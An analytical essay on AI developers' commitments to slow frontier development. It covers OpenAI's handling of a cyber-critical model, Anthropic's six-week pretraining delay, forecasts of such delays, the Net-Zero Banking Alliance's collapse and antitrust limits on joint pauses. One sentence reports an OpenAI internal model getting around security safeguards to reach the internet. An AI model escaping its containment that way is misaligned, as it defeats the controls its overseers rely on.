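OpenAI also made a promise to stop that did not mention competitors. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to "halt further development" of a model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, one such ability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

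OpenAI had to apply this rule in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

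This is consistent with the wording of the promise, which only required OpenAI to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the company judges its own compliance and can revise the framework while it has a valuable product waiting to be released.

Laws make some of these promises less voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet EU and Californian requirements, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but a regulator can ask how it decided.

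### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its chief executive disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had never promised this delay. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data.

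Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company delayed pretraining to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

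Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if rivals did not slow down.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project measured the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he and his colleagues think this figure is slightly too low. This postponement is much shorter than six weeks because the company's other research and development continues.

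The delay was meant to make dangerous models safer, but the estimate covers only how much later they will arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop thieves from copying its next model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous models arrive no later. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether its security has improved enough to prevent such a theft.

Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that following this rule as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

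Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but they are limited because researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Since both groups used the same forecasting model, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

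Doubts about the delay also show how hard such promises are to check. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, so delaying one training run would not necessarily mean the company was moving more slowly than it used to.

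OpenAI had also delayed training, in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both companies acknowledged that slowing down put them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's delay followed a failure, so it is weaker evidence that a company will slow down as a precaution.

### Whether a good example spreads

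*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for acting first because doing so starts a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety methods, and a responsible reputation attracts good employees. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

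This means that job candidates can reward a safety promise that customers cannot see. A skilled researcher may know far more than a chatbot's customers about how a company tests its models, and can refuse to work for one that tests them badly. If careful companies can hire better people, *v* may be positive even when customers pay nothing extra. However, Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has a strong incentive to present his company's example as influential.

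OpenAI's documents offer him some support. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Access for outside evaluators may be another example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving them access similar to employees'. The White House Accord then encouraged similar steps, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, responding to the government or trying to repair its reputation after its own incidents.

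Rivals may copy a company's reports and use of evaluators but not a long pause, which requires a much larger sacrifice. That sacrifice can still make the company more believable. Anyone can call for slower development, but giving up six weeks in a close race suggests that the company means it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months.

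Critics think the steps are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver should stop. Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

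Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended this position with rough numbers, supposing that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. By stopping alone, the careful company would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points.

That calculation assumes that rivals don't follow a developer that stops. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, and rivals would follow with probability *x*, stopping alone gives 60% + 30% × *x*. This is better than 80% only if *x* is above two thirds. A six-week delay risks much less of the lead, so it can be worthwhile even if rivals are less likely to follow. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, so less careful companies can make the same argument.

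A bad example can also spread. Mowshowitz gives the obvious reaction to Anthropic's change of policy, which is to ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot.

### How the banks' alliance fell apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost its members in this way. Forty-three banks founded it in April 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions from the businesses they financed to net zero by 2050, and to set targets for 2030. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members.

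The banks' promise was much like a promise to develop AI slowly. Ordinary customers could not see which companies their bank lent to, the whole world shared the benefit, and a bank that turned away an oil company could lose the business to another bank. The alliance also had powerful opponents, including 19 state attorneys general who in October 2022 demanded documents about membership from the six largest American banks.

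After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Goldman Sachs left on 6 December and Wells Fargo two weeks later. Citigroup and Bank of America left on 31 December, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan followed by 7 January. Canada's largest banks left in January and several Japanese banks in March.

In April 2025 the remaining members relaxed the rules and dropped the requirement to aim for no more than 1.5°C of warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in July and August. The alliance closed on 3 October, although most of its members had stayed.

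A small difference in one member's willingness to stay can determine how far such departures spread. Suppose ten banks join a pact. One leaves because of political pressure, a second will leave once one has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on, so all ten leave. If the second bank had been willing to stay until two others had gone, only the first would have left. An outsider could hardly have told the two pacts apart beforehand.

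The political pressure affected all the American banks at once, so some would have left even if no other bank had. We cannot tell from the sequence alone how many were reacting to each other. But each departure made it easier for the next bank to leave without standing out, and made the remaining members more exposed to criticism.

The pledge may also have had little effect while it lasted. A 2024 study of European lending by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted. Members may leave even an easily kept pledge if membership itself becomes a burden.

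A pact among AI developers would be more fragile in one respect, because there are so few developers. When Goldman Sachs left, the alliance lost less than 1% of its members. A pact of five developers would lose 20% when the first one left, and that one could be the developer the others most feared falling behind.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can protect itself from this danger by promising to act only if others do. In the example of the month's wait, suppose the five developers agree that nobody has to wait unless all five accept. A developer that refuses ends the agreement, so it can't free-ride on the other four as it could with an ordinary promise to wait. Refusing would save it $200 million but lose it protection worth $300 million, so it does better to accept.

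OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The company pledged to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project was "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would judge whether a rival met this description, so it could keep competing without openly breaking the promise.

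Anthropic's current policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clearly no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all the rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
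- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The promise for a company in the lead is limited, because a developer three months ahead could delay for about three months before a rival caught up and the promise no longer applied. The promise to match careful rivals could last longer, but it requires strong evidence about every one of them.

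Strong evidence that every rival is careful is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant rivals, all careful, and a check on each has a 90% chance of producing strong enough evidence. If the results are independent, the chance of confirming all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each check has a 70% chance, it falls to 24%. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack enough information and have to use its judgment.

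The outside organisations working inside OpenAI and the auditors that companies agreed to hire under the Accord could help if they said publicly whether the company met the condition. They would also need to check whether a delayed training run had started elsewhere under another name, which a report on one finished model would not reveal.

Even with perfect information, companies would not know who should go first. If two developers each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep their promises forever without slowing down. They need a common starting date, and setting one usually requires them to talk to each other.

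### When a joint pause could break the law

Competitors that discuss slowing down risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that limit competition. Felstead lists an agreement to pause development at certain danger levels among the useful ways for AI companies to cooperate, but he also lists restricting output among the possible legal problems. A pause agreement restricts output because the companies agree to keep a product off the market that they would otherwise have sold.

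Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies could argue that a short pause is different from a ban on competitive bids, but this would be risky.

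Fear of a lawsuit can be enough to end cooperation. Munich Re left the insurance industry's net-zero alliance in March 2023, citing antitrust risks. Within about two months, more than half the members had left. American state officials had raised similar concerns, but no court had ruled that the alliance was illegal.

A company that decides on its own to slow down is in a much safer legal position than one that agrees with rivals to do so, even if several companies independently make the same decision. The legal status of a public promise to slow down if rivals do is less clear. American regulators have treated inviting a competitor to raise prices as unlawful even when the competitor did not accept, and a conditional safety pledge could look like an invitation to limit output.

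In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead recommends such guidance, and possibly legislation to protect responsible collaboration. The need for guidance has grown because the government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in force since 2000, lapsed in 2024.

Companies can usually develop a common safety test if each remains free to decide when to release its products. An agreement on release dates would be much harder to defend. This is a problem for AI safety because a shared test does little to relieve the pressure to release first.

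A law could impose the same delay on competing developers even if they had not agreed to it. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Under such a law, American companies would lose less ground to each other by waiting, although it could not bind a developer in China.
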